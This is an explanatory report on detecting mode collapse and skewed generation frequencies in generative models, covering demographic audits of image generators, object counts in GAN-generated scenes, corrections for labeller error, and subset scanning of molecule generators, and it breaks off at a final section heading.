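# Finding what a generative model produces too often or too rarely: mode collapse and generation-frequency analysis

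## What over-generation, under-generation and mode collapse mean

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, texts, molecules or other objects resembling the examples in its training data. In this report, a generator is any generative model that works by sampling, which means that it combines a request, usually a written prompt, with random numbers to produce an output. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore give a different result each time, but over many repetitions each kind of result appears with a roughly stable frequency. Together, these frequencies are the generator's distribution.

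Researchers estimate the distribution by drawing many outputs, sorting them into kinds and counting, because they can't read it directly from the program. A language model does compute probabilities for individual text fragments, but the probability of "a story set at sea" is a sum over more texts than anyone could list. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) applied this method to two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. It used four prompts that mention no gender, such as "a person, photorealistic", and ran each one 400 times on each generator. Face-analysis software classified 93.7% of the people in the Gemini images as women, compared with 29.4% in the GPT images.

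No single picture in that collection shows the skew, because a photorealistic woman and a photorealistic man are both good answers to "a person". Reviewing images one at a time measures their quality but not how often each kind appears, so a reviewer could approve all 3,200 without learning that the two systems have nearly opposite defaults.

### Kinds of skew

A mode is one kind of output, such as one class of object, one chemical family or one story plot. Mode collapse occurs when a generator's outputs concentrate on a few modes. The term comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. Such a generator sometimes ends up producing only a handful of images that reliably pass as real. Mode dropping occurs when a mode in the reference is absent or nearly absent from the outputs.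 In Balestri's sample, the software classified none of the 1,600 Gemini faces as Black or Asian, and none of the 1,600 GPT faces as Middle Eastern. Sampling can establish only that a group is nearly absent, because a group with a true frequency of about 0.19% would still fail to appear in 1,600 draws one time in twenty.

Many skews are milder or more local than either of these. An over-generated subset is a describable group of outputs whose share is well above its share in the reference, and an under-generated subset is one whose share is well below it. The description may combine several features, and a combination can be badly skewed even when each feature's share is close to the reference. Suppose that 100 portraits show 50 women and 50 men, and that 50 of the people are young and 50 old. Separate counts of gender and age would not reveal it if all the women were young and all the men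 old. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found a real case among eight image generators, where faces that software classified as young, Black and female made up 1.3% of the output on average, a quarter of the rate they expected from an unbiased generator.

Generation-frequency analysis groups a model's outputs by their features and compares each group's frequency with a reference. The term is also the name of a specific method for molecules, which uses a subset scan, an automated search over combinations of feature values for the group that differs most from expectation.

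Model collapse, which is distinct from mode collapse, is the degradation that occurs when each new model trains mainly on the previous model's output. Rare kinds of data disappear first, because a finite batch of generated examples may contain none of them, leaving the next model nothing to learn them from. Later generations lose most of their variety and begin to confuse concepts. Keeping the original data in the training mix at every round appears to prevent this. Model collapse is one possible cause of mode collapse, which describes the state of a single generator, whatever the cause. A language model can also lose variety without training on generated text, for instance when its developers tune it towards the answers that human raters prefer.

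### Shares, sampling error and odds

The simplest measure of frequency is the sample share, which is the number of outputs of one kind divided by the total number of outputs. A second sample would give a slightly different share. For n independent outputs and a share p, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 outputs and a share of 50%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs.

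Small samples can mislead. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that the nurse was a woman in all ten images that the image generator Grok-2 produced from a neutral prompt. Women make up 87% of registered nurses in the United States, and a generator that matched this share exactly would still produce ten women out of ten about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25).

The formula also covers only random sampling error. It leaves out errors by the software that sorts the outputs and the choice of prompt, which can matter far more. With 400 images per prompt, GPT Image 1.5 produced 0.8% women for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone". The overall figure of 29.4% is an average across four prompts with very different results, and a different set of four would have changed it.

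Odds are another way to express a frequency. If 950 of 1,000 portraits show women, the share is 95% and the odds are 950 to 50, or 19. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome inside a group by its odds outside the group. For example, in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 generated images of eye doctors with 1,000 from search engines, and found stethoscopes in 17% of the generated images and 2% of the others. Suppose the group is all images with a stethoscope and the outcome is that an image is generated. About 170 images in the group are generated and 20 are not, so the odds are 8.5. Outside the group the counts are 830 and 980, so the odds are 0.85. The odds ratio is therefore about 10. A ratio of 1 would mean stethoscopes were equally common in both sets.

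The odds ratio is useful here because it does not depend on the arbitrary sizes of the two sets. If the researchers had pooled twice as many generated images, both odds would have doubled and their ratio would have stayed the same. But readers easily mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of frequencies. The two ratios are close for rare features and differ more for common ones.

### Embeddings and effective numbers

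Many features are harder to name and count than stethoscopes, and some outputs differ in ways for which nobody has prepared a list of categories. In these cases researchers use an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a trained network computes for each output so that similar outputs lie close together. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose portrait A has the embedding (1, 0), portrait B (0.8, 0.6) and portrait C (0, 1). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. When the squares of each list's entries add up to 1, as they do here, it is the sum of the products of matching entries. A and B score 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, which makes them close, while A and C score 0, which makes them unrelated. The network determines what counts as similar, so it may place two portraits together because of a white coat when the researcher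 cares about the faces.

An effective number condenses a whole set of frequencies into one figure. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains the idea through its origin in ecology: a habitat with an effective number of h is as diverse as one made up of h equally abundant species. The version used most often here starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random draw is. Multiply each share p by its natural logarithm, add up the results, reverse the sign, and take the exponential:

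effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If four kinds of portrait each make up 25% of a collection, the effective number of kinds is 4. If one kind makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the entropy is 0.59 and the effective number is 1.8. All four kinds still occur, but the collection has slightly less variety than one with two equally common kinds.

The effective number of modes shows collapse well but is poor at showing local skews. If a generator has 100 equally common modes and one of them triples in frequency, from 1% to 3%, at the expense of all the others, the effective number falls from 100 to 98.7. If the generator instead drops one mode completely, the effective number falls to 99. Changes this small would not attract attention, though either fault could matter a great deal to somebody.

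When there is no list of kinds, the same formula can be applied to similarities between outputs. *The Vendi Score* (2022), by Friedman and Dieng, introduced this variant, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the steps. One builds a table of the similarity between every pair of n outputs, scales it, and computes its eigenvalues, which are numbers that sum to one and indicate how many independent directions of variation the table contains. These replace the shares in the formula. The result is 1 if all outputs are identical and n if no two have anything in common. Portraits A and B have a similarity of 0.8, which gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.4.

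An effective number depends on the method used to compute it, so it is less objective than it looks. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) applied several versions to 73 websites that people had designed with AI assistance. When the sites were sorted into six archetypes, and each site that fitted none was counted as its own kind, the Shannon version gave 8.0 and a version that gives more weight to common kinds gave 6.0. A similarity-based score, which needs no sorting, gave 12.0. All three are legitimate, so an effective number is informative mainly when compared with another computed the same way.

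### Too frequent compared with what

None of these measures alone can show that a frequency is too high. Suppose a generator receives the prompt "a portrait of a nurse" 1,000 times and produces 950 images of women, or 95%, with a sampling margin of about 1.4 points. Suppose also that women appear in 97% of the training images whose captions mention a nurse. The table compares the 95% with this invented training figure, the real share of women among nurses in US labour statistics, and equal shares.

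| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap | Odds ratio | Verdict on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training captions (invented) | 97% | −2 points | 0.6 | slightly under-generated |
| US labour statistics | 87% | +8 points | 2.8 | over-generated |
| Equal shares | 50% | +45 points | 19 | heavily over-generated |

Here the odds ratio is the odds that a generated portrait shows a woman, divided by the odds of a woman in the reference. The effective number should also be compared with a reference. Out of a possible 2, it is 1.2 for the generated portraits and 1.5 for the actual nursing workforce, so the 1.2 is weaker evidence of collapse than it would seem without the comparison.

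The choice of reference determines what a comparison measures. Comparing the output with the training data shows whether the generator reproduces what it learned from. Comparing it with labour statistics shows whether its pictures resemble the profession in one country in one year. Comparing it with equal shares shows how far it is from a standard that someone has chosen on other grounds. The choice matters in Gandhi and colleagues' study of eye-doctor images, where men made up 69% of the generated images, 64% of the search-engine images and 71 to 73% of the North American profession. The generated images were closer to parity than the real workforce, but they slightly under-represented men relative to it.

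Public preference offers some guidance but cannot settle the matter. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, showed 719 Americans sets of pictures with different gender mixes and asked which mix was appropriate. The answers followed what participants believed the real proportions to be, with a modest shift towards parity for nurses, chief executives and terrorists. Those beliefs were inexact, as participants put men at 24% of nurses, nearly twice the official share. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) presents a system that must declare its target distribution before it generates anything, with equal shares across skin types as the default where statistics are missing or unreliable. The declaration at least records the standard, so others can dispute it or check the output against it.

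The nurse example has a real counterpart in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with public weights. Each version produced 100 images for each of 20 occupations, using five phrasings of each prompt. Women made up 58% to 65% of the nurses, depending on the version. Compared with the 87% in the labour statistics, the generators under-produced female nurses by 22 to 29 percentage points, but compared with an equal split, the same images over-represent them by 8 to 15 points. The margin of error is almost 10 points, so only the highest of the four figures is clearly different from 50%.

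Software classified the people in this audit's images by gender. One author checked 50 images and agreed with the software on 48, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Even if every error had turned a woman into a man, a generator that produced 87% women would have registered around 75%, so misclassification at that rate cannot explain the shortfall. The reference percentages are less certain for some other occupations. "Cleaner" might mean a janitor (29% women) or a housekeeper (89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Only 8 to 20% of the generated cleaners were women, so women are underrepresented under either meaning, but the size of the gap depends on which one is used. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

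### Matching the reference to the request

Even a reference drawn from the generator's own training data can be the wrong one. Researchers had reported for some years that image generators exaggerate the stereotypes in their data, which is called bias amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested this on Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions were public. For each of 62 occupations, they measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated images, then subtracted the same distance for training images whose captions mention the occupation. For example, women made up 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of those in the training data, so the distances are 40 and 25 points and the amplification is 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and four prompts was 12.57 points.

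However, more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, whereas prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" did not. Captions mentioned gender most often when it was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the training images of female mechanics had a caption that mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images, so the amplification disappeared for engineers.

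Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison for all occupations with better-matched captions. Leaving out captions that state a gender reduced the average from 12.57 to 8.66 points. Selecting instead the captions whose embeddings were closest to the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and raised the average cosine similarity between captions and prompts from 0.385 to 0.704. Both steps together reduced it to 4.35. When they used the training captions as prompts, 0.68 points remained. That figure makes the generator look slightly better than it is, because a caption such as "female mechanic" specifies the gender. On captions that state no gender, 2.05 points remained.

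So most of the apparent amplification came from comparing answers to one kind of request with data about another, though two of the four prompts still showed a statistically significant excess after both corrections. The output is still just as unbalanced for users, who type short prompts and get engineers of whom one in ten is a woman. A developer who wanted a different share would have to look first at the captions and data, because the training process had mostly reproduced what they contained.

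Seshadri and colleagues could run these tests because they had the training data. Many companies do not publish theirs, and there are no labour statistics for jokes, story plots or advice. Researchers without either can give the same prompts to another model or an earlier release of the same one, or collect what human writers produce for the same request. Where none of these substitutes is available or convincing, they can work out a null comparison, which is the value the measure would take if the suspected effect were absent. The substitutes have their own skews. If two models favour the same plot, comparing them will not reveal the excess. Comparing a model with an earlier release can show what has changed since then, but not what was already wrong.

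## Counting objects in generated bedrooms and churches

When the training data are available, the simplest way to look for a skew is to run the same labelling program over the generated and training images and compare the label counts. Researchers developed this method on image generators that date from 2017 to 2019. Those generators are obsolete, so their particular faults are mainly of historical interest, but later methods grew out of this one and share several of its weaknesses.

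The generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of model that learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real. The second network usually scores images one at a time, so a generator can still score well when it covers only part of the data.

### Whether a balanced dataset stays balanced

Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Perspective on GAN Distributions*, tested whether a GAN trained on equally common classes also generates them equally often. They trained a classifier on labelled images and a GAN on the same images without the labels. They then drew as many images from the GAN as the training set contained and ran the classifier on them. One task used 150,000 photographs split equally among bedrooms, kitchens and classrooms, and another used 250,000 split equally among five types of room. These photographs came from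 LSUN, a public collection of scenes. Further tasks used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

The charts of class frequencies show a fairly even split among three types of room, but when there were five, some types almost disappeared. Classifier errors can't explain this if the classifier was about as accurate on generated images as on real ones, where it was right 93.7% of the time. Even if every error had removed images from a single class, the classifier would still have assigned about 14% of images to that class instead of 20%. The dominant class often changed during training, and different GANs tended to collapse onto the same classes. Which GAN did best depended on the data. The Wasserstein GAN, for example, collapsed clearly on faces but relatively little on rooms.

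Balanced labels do not rule out collapse within a class, because a generator could draw nearly the same kitchen every time. Santurkar and colleagues tested for this by training a separate GAN for each class, so the balance was fixed in advance, and then training a simple classifier on the generated images. The classifier told men from women in new photographs with 88.8% accuracy after training on 136,522 real portraits, and with 84.0% accuracy after training on the same number of images from Wasserstein GANs. A random sample of about 270 real portraits worked almost as well as the GAN images, at 83.8%, and generating ten times as many images did not help. Poor image quality may explain part of the gap, but the separate classifier agreed with the intended label for 98% of the Wasserstein GAN images, so most were at least recognisable.

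### From types of room to types of object

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, applied the same idea to the contents of each picture. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 object classes, such as bed, curtain and person. For each class, they compared the mean area it covered per image in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images. They tested three GANs trained on LSUN bedrooms (WGAN-GP, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN) and a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of church exteriors.

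WGAN-GP's bedrooms had too few pixels of beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the training data on all three but generated too few pixels of doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN's bedrooms lacked people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture. Its churches had too few pixels of people, cars, fences, palm trees and signboards. Bau and colleagues add on their project page that the churches had too many pixels of earth, rivers and rock.

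People were among the classes that the generator neglected, even though they are more common than fountains in the church photographs, so rarity alone does not explain the pattern. Bau and colleagues left the cause open. One plausible explanation is that a badly drawn person makes an image recognizable as generated, while a church with nobody in front of it looks normal.

To summarise the differences in one number, Bau and colleagues defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD):

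FSD = ‖μg − μt‖² + Tr(Σg + Σt − 2(ΣgΣt)^½)

μg and μt list the mean area of every class in the generated and training images. The covariance matrices Σg and Σt contain how much each class's area varies between images and how the areas of different classes vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single class, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if curtains cover 5% of the average training image, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and 3% of the average generated image, with a standard deviation of 3, the FSD is (5 − 3)² + (6 − 3)² = 13 squared percentage points.

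Two samples of real photographs would also differ slightly by chance, so an FSD above zero does not by itself indicate a fault. Bau and colleagues therefore compared one random sample of 10,000 real bedrooms with another as a null comparison, in which any difference must come from sampling.

| Images compared with 10,000 real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
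| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

Even the best of the three generators is four times as far from the training data as a second sample of real photographs is. For churches, comparing two samples of real photographs gave 2.57. Each real-to-real figure comes from a single pair of samples, so it indicates the size of the noise but not how much it varies.

The formula comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard quality score that compares image embeddings instead of object areas. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, notes that such single-number scores mix image quality with diversity and are therefore poorly suited to diagnosis. The FSD has the advantage of being computed from named object classes, so a researcher can trace the total back to the beds and curtains. However, because it squares the gaps, a class whose mean area is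 off by 5 percentage points adds 2,500 times as much through its mean as one that is off by 0.1 points. A generator could therefore drop a small object completely with almost no effect on its FSD, although the class-by-class comparison would show the loss.

### Whether the generator could have drawn the object

An object missing from 10,000 generated images might still appear in images made from other random numbers, so counting can't show that the generator is unable to produce it. To investigate this, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and looked for the closest image the generator could make to each.

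The obvious approach is to search for the random numbers that reproduce the photograph. This failed for Progressive GAN, which has 15 layers, meaning successive stages of computation. The search got stuck on poor matches even when the target was one of the generator's own images, so a poor match to a photograph would have proved nothing. Their alternative, layer inversion, searches for the input to the later layers only:

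1. For each layer, train a small network that estimates the layer's input from its output. The generator supplies unlimited examples for which the correct answer is known.
2. Chain these networks together and fine-tune the result, so that it estimates a full set of random numbers from a photograph.
3. Feed the estimate through the early layers to obtain a starting point for the search.
4. Adjust the values inside the early layers until the later layers produce the closest match to the photograph, with a penalty for large adjustments.
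5. Compare the reconstruction with the photograph and see which objects are missing.

The later layers can make any image that the whole generator can make, because the early layers supply the input they need. If no input to the later layers produces an image, then no random numbers fed to the whole generator will produce it either. However, the later layers may be able to draw a person from an input that the early layers never supply, so reconstructing a person successfully does not prove that the whole generator can draw one.

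A failed reconstruction is informative only if the search is reliable. Bau and colleagues tested the search on 100 images from the generator itself, for which a perfect match must exist, and it recovered them with an accuracy above 99%. This suggests that a failed search is unlikely to explain a missing object, but does not prove it. Photographs differ from the test images, and the penalty in step 4 discourages inputs far from the starting point, so the search could miss a good match for an unusual photograph.

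The reconstructions showed that the generator left the objects out rather than drawing them badly. Where a photograph had a large human figure in front of a church, the generator produced a plausible church with nobody there. MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model’s blind spots* shows a reconstruction that omits a pair of newlyweds. The generator also omitted vehicles, signs and monuments. Someone who inspected the generated churches one by one would therefore find no deformed people, and might never notice that people were scarce.

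The reconstructions suggest that Progressive GAN's low count of people reflects real omissions, rather than people drawn too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. Bau and colleagues applied layer inversion to Progressive GAN but not to WGAN-GP, so some of the beds missing from WGAN-GP's counts may be present but drawn too poorly to be recognised.

### Errors by the labeller

Even an accurate classifier can distort a frequency estimate. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) compared crowd workers' labels with those of automatic classifiers on about 9,000 faces from each of two later GANs. The crowd workers labelled 64.2% of the faces from one of them, StyleGAN2, as women. The best classifier, which was about 97% accurate on average, gave 61.0%. It recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, so it mislabelled more women as men than men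 as women. A weaker classifier, 86% accurate on average, gave 53.2%, which would make a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can undo most of the damage:

corrected share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The best classifier has a true positive rate of 0.947 and a false positive rate (the share of men labelled as women) of 0.017. The corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, within half a percentage point of the hand count. The correction matters most for rare classes. Teo and colleagues also used a classifier that labelled 2.5% of men as women, so a generator that never drew a woman would still appear to draw some.

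Comparing generated images with real ones is safer than measuring a share alone, if the same labeller handles both. When its error rates are the same on the two sets, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which is 0.93 here. Equal error rates therefore shrink the gap slightly but can't create one. A labeller that does worse on generated images, for instance because they are blurred, can create a false gap. Teo and colleagues found that error rates on real images closely approximated those on generated ones, but they checked only gender and hair colour in realistic faces, which is weak evidence for 336 classes of object in cluttered rooms.

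Equal error rates also become less likely when the label divides a continuous range. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the label-and-count test on diffusion models, which refine random noise into a picture and have largely replaced GANs. The researchers trained the models on CelebA portraits, generated 10,000 faces and used one classifier to compare how often facial attributes appeared in the generated and real portraits. For clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses and hats, the average difference was as low as 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling or looking young, it was at least 3.25 points.

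The figure for smiles could be larger even if the generator handles smiles no worse than glasses. A classifier gives each face a score and labels it "smiling" if the score exceeds a threshold. If every generated face scored slightly higher than a real counterpart, the measured share of smiling faces would rise by the proportion that had been just below the threshold. Far more faces are borderline cases of smiling than of wearing glasses, so the same small change in scores moves many more of them across the threshold.

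Zhang and colleagues checked that the differences exceeded sampling error by comparing random samples of real portraits with the full set they came from. This check doesn't account for the reference portraits showing different celebrities from the training portraits, so some of the 0.71 points may reflect who was in each set. BigGAN, a GAN in the same study, had considerably larger differences than the biggest diffusion model, although the two scored similarly on image quality.

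### What the counts leave out

A labeller can find only the classes it was trained to recognise. When Bau and colleagues reconstructed photographs of churches, some architectural styles disappeared while the overall shape of the building survived. An object count would include a building in both the photograph and the reconstruction, so it would miss the lost style. Finding such losses automatically requires a wider set of categories, such as visual concepts that a network has learned without labels.

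Area is also an imperfect measure of how many objects a picture contains. One lamp that covers 2% of a picture counts the same as two that cover 1% each, so a shortage of person pixels could mean fewer people or smaller ones. The reconstructions suggest that size matters here, since the church generator omitted large figures. A program that counted separate figures could distinguish fewer people from smaller ones, but it would not detect the error if a generator drew the right number of people and made them all tiny.

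Finally, the average for each class can match even when combinations of objects appear too often or too rarely, just as separate counts of gender and age can miss a skew in their combination. The covariance terms in the FSD reflect such mismatches only for pairs of classes, and only as part of the total. Finding a skew in a larger combination of features requires searching over the combinations themselves.

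## Scanning molecule generators for the most over-generated subset

A molecule generator proposes chemical structures, and its developers hope a few will be useful as drugs or materials. A computer can calculate many properties of each structure, such as its weight or number of rings, but comparing generated and training molecules one property at a time would miss a combination of properties that the model generates too often or too rarely. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that no choice of architecture can by itself prevent such distortions in small subpopulations.

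*Domain-agnostic and Multi-level Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), by Tadesse and colleagues, introduced MPEGO, a framework for evaluating generators at several levels of detail. One part, Generation Frequency Analysis (GFA), searches combinations of properties for the group of molecules that a generator over-produces most. It returns a description of the group that a chemist can read, such as "light and fat-soluble", and a measure of the excess. Another part gives each property an independence score, which indicates how weakly the property is related to whether a molecule came from the generator. Each score covers only one property, so it has the same limit as a single-feature count.

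### One pool with two labels

GFA pools generated molecules with training molecules and labels the generated ones 1 and the training ones 0. The expected share, μ, is the proportion of 1s in the pool, which is 50% if both sets are the same size. With equal sets, a generator that reproduced the training distribution perfectly would supply about half of the molecules in any group, such as the light ones or the heavy ones. If 80% of a group came from the generator, it would be producing that kind of molecule four times as often as it occurs in the training data.

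The search method is multi-dimensional subset scanning, an existing technique for detecting unusual patterns in data. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2017) adapted it to find groups of people for whom a risk model's predictions are systematically wrong. They compared each person's outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffended, with the model's predicted probability. GFA replaces the outcome with a label marking each molecule as generated or from the training set, and replaces the prediction with the constant μ.

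The scan compares two hypotheses about a group S:

- Null hypothesis: every molecule in the pool has the same odds of being a generated one, μ/(1 − μ).
- Alternative hypothesis: inside S the odds are q times as high, with q greater than 1, and outside S they are still μ/(1 − μ).

Under the alternative, a molecule in S has a probability of qμ/(1 − μ + qμ) of being generated and (1 − μ)/(1 − μ + qμ) of coming from the training data. Under the null hypothesis these probabilities are μ and 1 − μ. Dividing the first pair by the second gives q/(1 − μ + qμ) for each generated molecule and 1/(1 − μ + qμ) for each training molecule. The ratios for all the molecules in S, multiplied together, show how much better the alternative explains the labels. If S has N molecules and k of them are generated, the logarithm of this product is

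score(q) = k ln q − N ln(1 − μ + qμ)

This is a Bernoulli score, named after the distribution of a single yes-or-no outcome. Molecules outside S don't affect it, because their odds are the same under both hypotheses.

### The best value of q

The scan gives each group the value of q that suits it best. At the maximum the derivative of the score is zero, so k/q = Nμ/(1 − μ + qμ). Writing p for the observed share k/N and solving for q gives

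q = [p/(1 − p)] / [μ/(1 − μ)]

The best multiplier is therefore the odds observed in the group divided by the expected odds. With this value, 1 − μ + qμ simplifies to (1 − μ)/(1 − p), and the score becomes

score = N × [p ln(p/μ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − μ))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and expected shares, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals μ and grows as p moves away from μ. McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018) obtain the same product of group size and divergence for a closely related score in *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*.

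The score therefore depends on both the size of a group and the strength of its skew. With an expected share of 50%, a group of ten molecules with nine generated scores 3.7. A group of 1,000 with 600 generated scores 20.1 despite its much milder skew, because the share in a group that large is unlikely to deviate that far from 50% by chance.

### Light, fat-soluble molecules from GCPN

The generators scanned in the MPEGO paper include GCPN, a neural network that builds a molecule by adding atoms and bonds step by step. The reference was ZINC, a public database of purchasable compounds. The highest-scoring group consisted of molecules with a weight below 258.1 and a LogP of at least 1.31. LogP measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much better a substance dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. A LogP of 1.31 means that the substance's concentration is about 20 times as high in the oily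 solvent as in water. Ibuprofen, for example, would belong to this group.

Of the 5,228 molecules in the group, 4,644 (88.8%) were generated, compared with an expected 50%, and the other 584 came from ZINC. The published odds ratio of 13.98 fits a pool of 10,000 molecules from each source, which gives the following counts.

| | Generated | ZINC | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and fat-soluble | 4,644 | 584 | 88.8% |
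| All other molecules | 5,356 | 9,416 | 36.3% |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50.0% |

About 46% of GCPN's molecules are light and fat-soluble, compared with 6% of the molecules in ZINC. The best q is 4,644/584, or 7.95. Because the two sets are the same size, this means GCPN produces such molecules about eight times as often as they occur in ZINC. The odds ratio is higher because it compares the group with the rest of the pool, where only 36.3% of molecules are generated, whereas q compares it with the whole pool, where 50% are.

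Because of this excess, the other kinds of molecule make up only 54% of GCPN's output, compared with 94% of ZINC, so on average they appear a little over half as often as they do in ZINC. The scan does not show what causes the excess. Perhaps a generator that builds molecules step by step tends to stop too early, but testing that would require experiments on the generator.

### Twelve missing points

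The formula gives this group a score of 1,793.62, but the published score is 1,781.62, exactly 12 lower, which rounding cannot explain. In all twelve scans that the MPEGO team published, the published score is lower than the formula's by an even whole number, ranging from 2 to 22.

The likely explanation is a complexity penalty, which subtracts points for long descriptions. Zhang and Neill use one to keep the winning group easy to understand. Without a penalty, their scan of data on criminal defendants found a group defined by four features, with a score of 28.6. With a penalty, it found a group defined by two features, men under 25, and the score fell only to 24.5. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for finding bias in machine-learning models, includes a version of the scan with an adjustable penalty for the number of features and feature values.

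GFA divides each property's range into bins, and a deduction of two points for each bin in a group's description would produce the published scores. GCPN's group would then cover six bins, which is possible with two properties of five bins each. This is an inference, because the MPEGO team does not mention a penalty. A deduction of 12 is negligible for a score near 1,800. But if the inference is right, the four scans with a gap of 2 each found a single bin of a single property, and ordinary single-feature counts would also have revealed that skew.

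### Searching 888 million groups

GFA used six properties with five bins each. A group includes one or more bins from each property. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to choose from five bins, so six properties give 31⁶, or about 888 million, possible groups. A modern computer could score them all once, but each additional property multiplies the number of groups by 31, and a significance test requires repeating the search many times.

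A shortcut called linear-time subset scanning makes the search much faster. Suppose the scan has fixed its selections for five of the properties and is looking for the best bins of the sixth, molecular weight. It sorts the weight bins by their generated share, then scores the first bin alone, the first two together, the first three, and so on. One of these five groups must have the highest score of all 31 possible groups, so the scan can skip the other 26. The table shows an invented example with 250 generated and 250 training molecules.

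| Weight bin | Generated | Training | Share | Score of this bin and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 80 | 20 | 80% | 19.3 |
| Light | 70 | 30 | 70% | 26.2 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 50% | 17.0 |
| Heavy | 30 | 70 | 30% | 4.5 |
| Heaviest | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0 |

The best group combines the two lightest bins. Adding the second bin lowers the share from 80% to 75%, but the group's larger size outweighs the drop.

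The shortcut works because, for any fixed q, the best group consists of the bins at the top of the sorted list. Each bin separately adds to the total score its number of generated molecules times ln q, minus its size times ln(1 − μ + qμ). This amount is positive only if the bin's generated share exceeds ln(1 − μ + qμ)/ln q, so the best group contains every bin above that threshold and no others. This is true for every q, including the best one. In the example, the best q is 3 and the threshold is 63%, so the group contains only the bins with shares of 80% and 70%.

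The shortcut handles one property at a time. To cover all of them, Zhang and Neill's procedure works as follows:

1. Start from some selection of bins for every property.
2. Put the properties in random order.
3. For the first property, consider all its bins again and find the best selection, given the current selections for the other properties.
4. Do the same for each remaining property in turn.
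5. Repeat from step 2 until a full round no longer raises the score.

In simulations by McFowland and colleagues, a similar procedure needed no more than five rounds on average. The search can still miss the highest-scoring group. Suppose a pool contains 100 molecules of each of four types. The model generates 70 of the light, water-soluble molecules, 90 of the heavy, fat-soluble ones, and only 20 of each of the other two types. A search that begins with the light, water-soluble molecules finds a score of 8.2. Adding either the heavy, water-soluble molecules or the light, fat-soluble ones lowers the generated share to 45%, so the search stops. The heavy, fat-soluble molecules would score 36.8, but reaching them requires changing both properties at once.

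The usual remedy is to run the search several times from random starting points and keep the highest score. AIF360 uses ten starts by default. McFowland and colleagues note that repeated starts find groups close to the best with high probability but are not guaranteed to find the best one.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) gives an exact method for a similar problem, finding the group whose frequency differs most between two samples. It expresses the task as linear constraints with whole-number variables and passes it to a mixed-integer solver, a program that can prove it has found the best solution. A researcher can set a minimum group size to exclude groups too small to measure reliably. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), measuring this largest difference requires far fewer samples than comparing the full distributions.

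The exact method uses the plain difference between two frequencies, so it does not always rank groups in the same order as GFA. Suppose 10,000 generated molecules are compared with 10,000 training molecules. One group makes up 3% of the generated molecules and none of the training molecules, a difference of 3 percentage points. Another makes up 30% of the generated molecules and 24% of the training molecules, a difference of 6 points. The exact method would rank the second group higher, while GFA would rank the first higher, with a score of 208 compared with 33. GFA is therefore better suited to finding a rare kind of molecule that is absent from the training set, and the exact method to finding a broad shift. The exact method also describes a group by one value per feature, which makes it less natural for expressing a range that spans several bins.

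### Significance after a search

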